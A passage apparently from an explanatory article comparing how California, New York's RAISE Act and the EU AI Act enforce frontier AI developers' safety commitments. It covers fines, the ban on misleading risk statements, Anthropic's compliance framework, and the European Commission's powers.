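| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator | The state | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
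| EU AI Act | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models | The Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also requires large developers to follow the framework they publish. Lying about these subjects is now legally riskier than telling the truth, so such statements are no longer pure cheap talk.

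The maximum fine for one violation is small, though. Anthropic's share sale raised about 81,000 times as much. A public finding that a company had lied would probably hurt it more than the fine, and an official investigation makes such a finding more likely.

The law also does little to stop companies from weakening their promises. A company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. It can also choose which document the law applies to. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic meets its legal duties with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin complains, among other things, that this framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. If he is right, the state can enforce the weaker document, while many of the promises people care about most remain voluntary.

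The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Losing access to European customers could cost even more, so the threat might outweigh the cost of a fairly long pause.

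The Commission has been able to enforce these rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strict it will be. The rules also apply whether or not a company makes voluntary promises. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but the Commission can still fine it for breaking the law.
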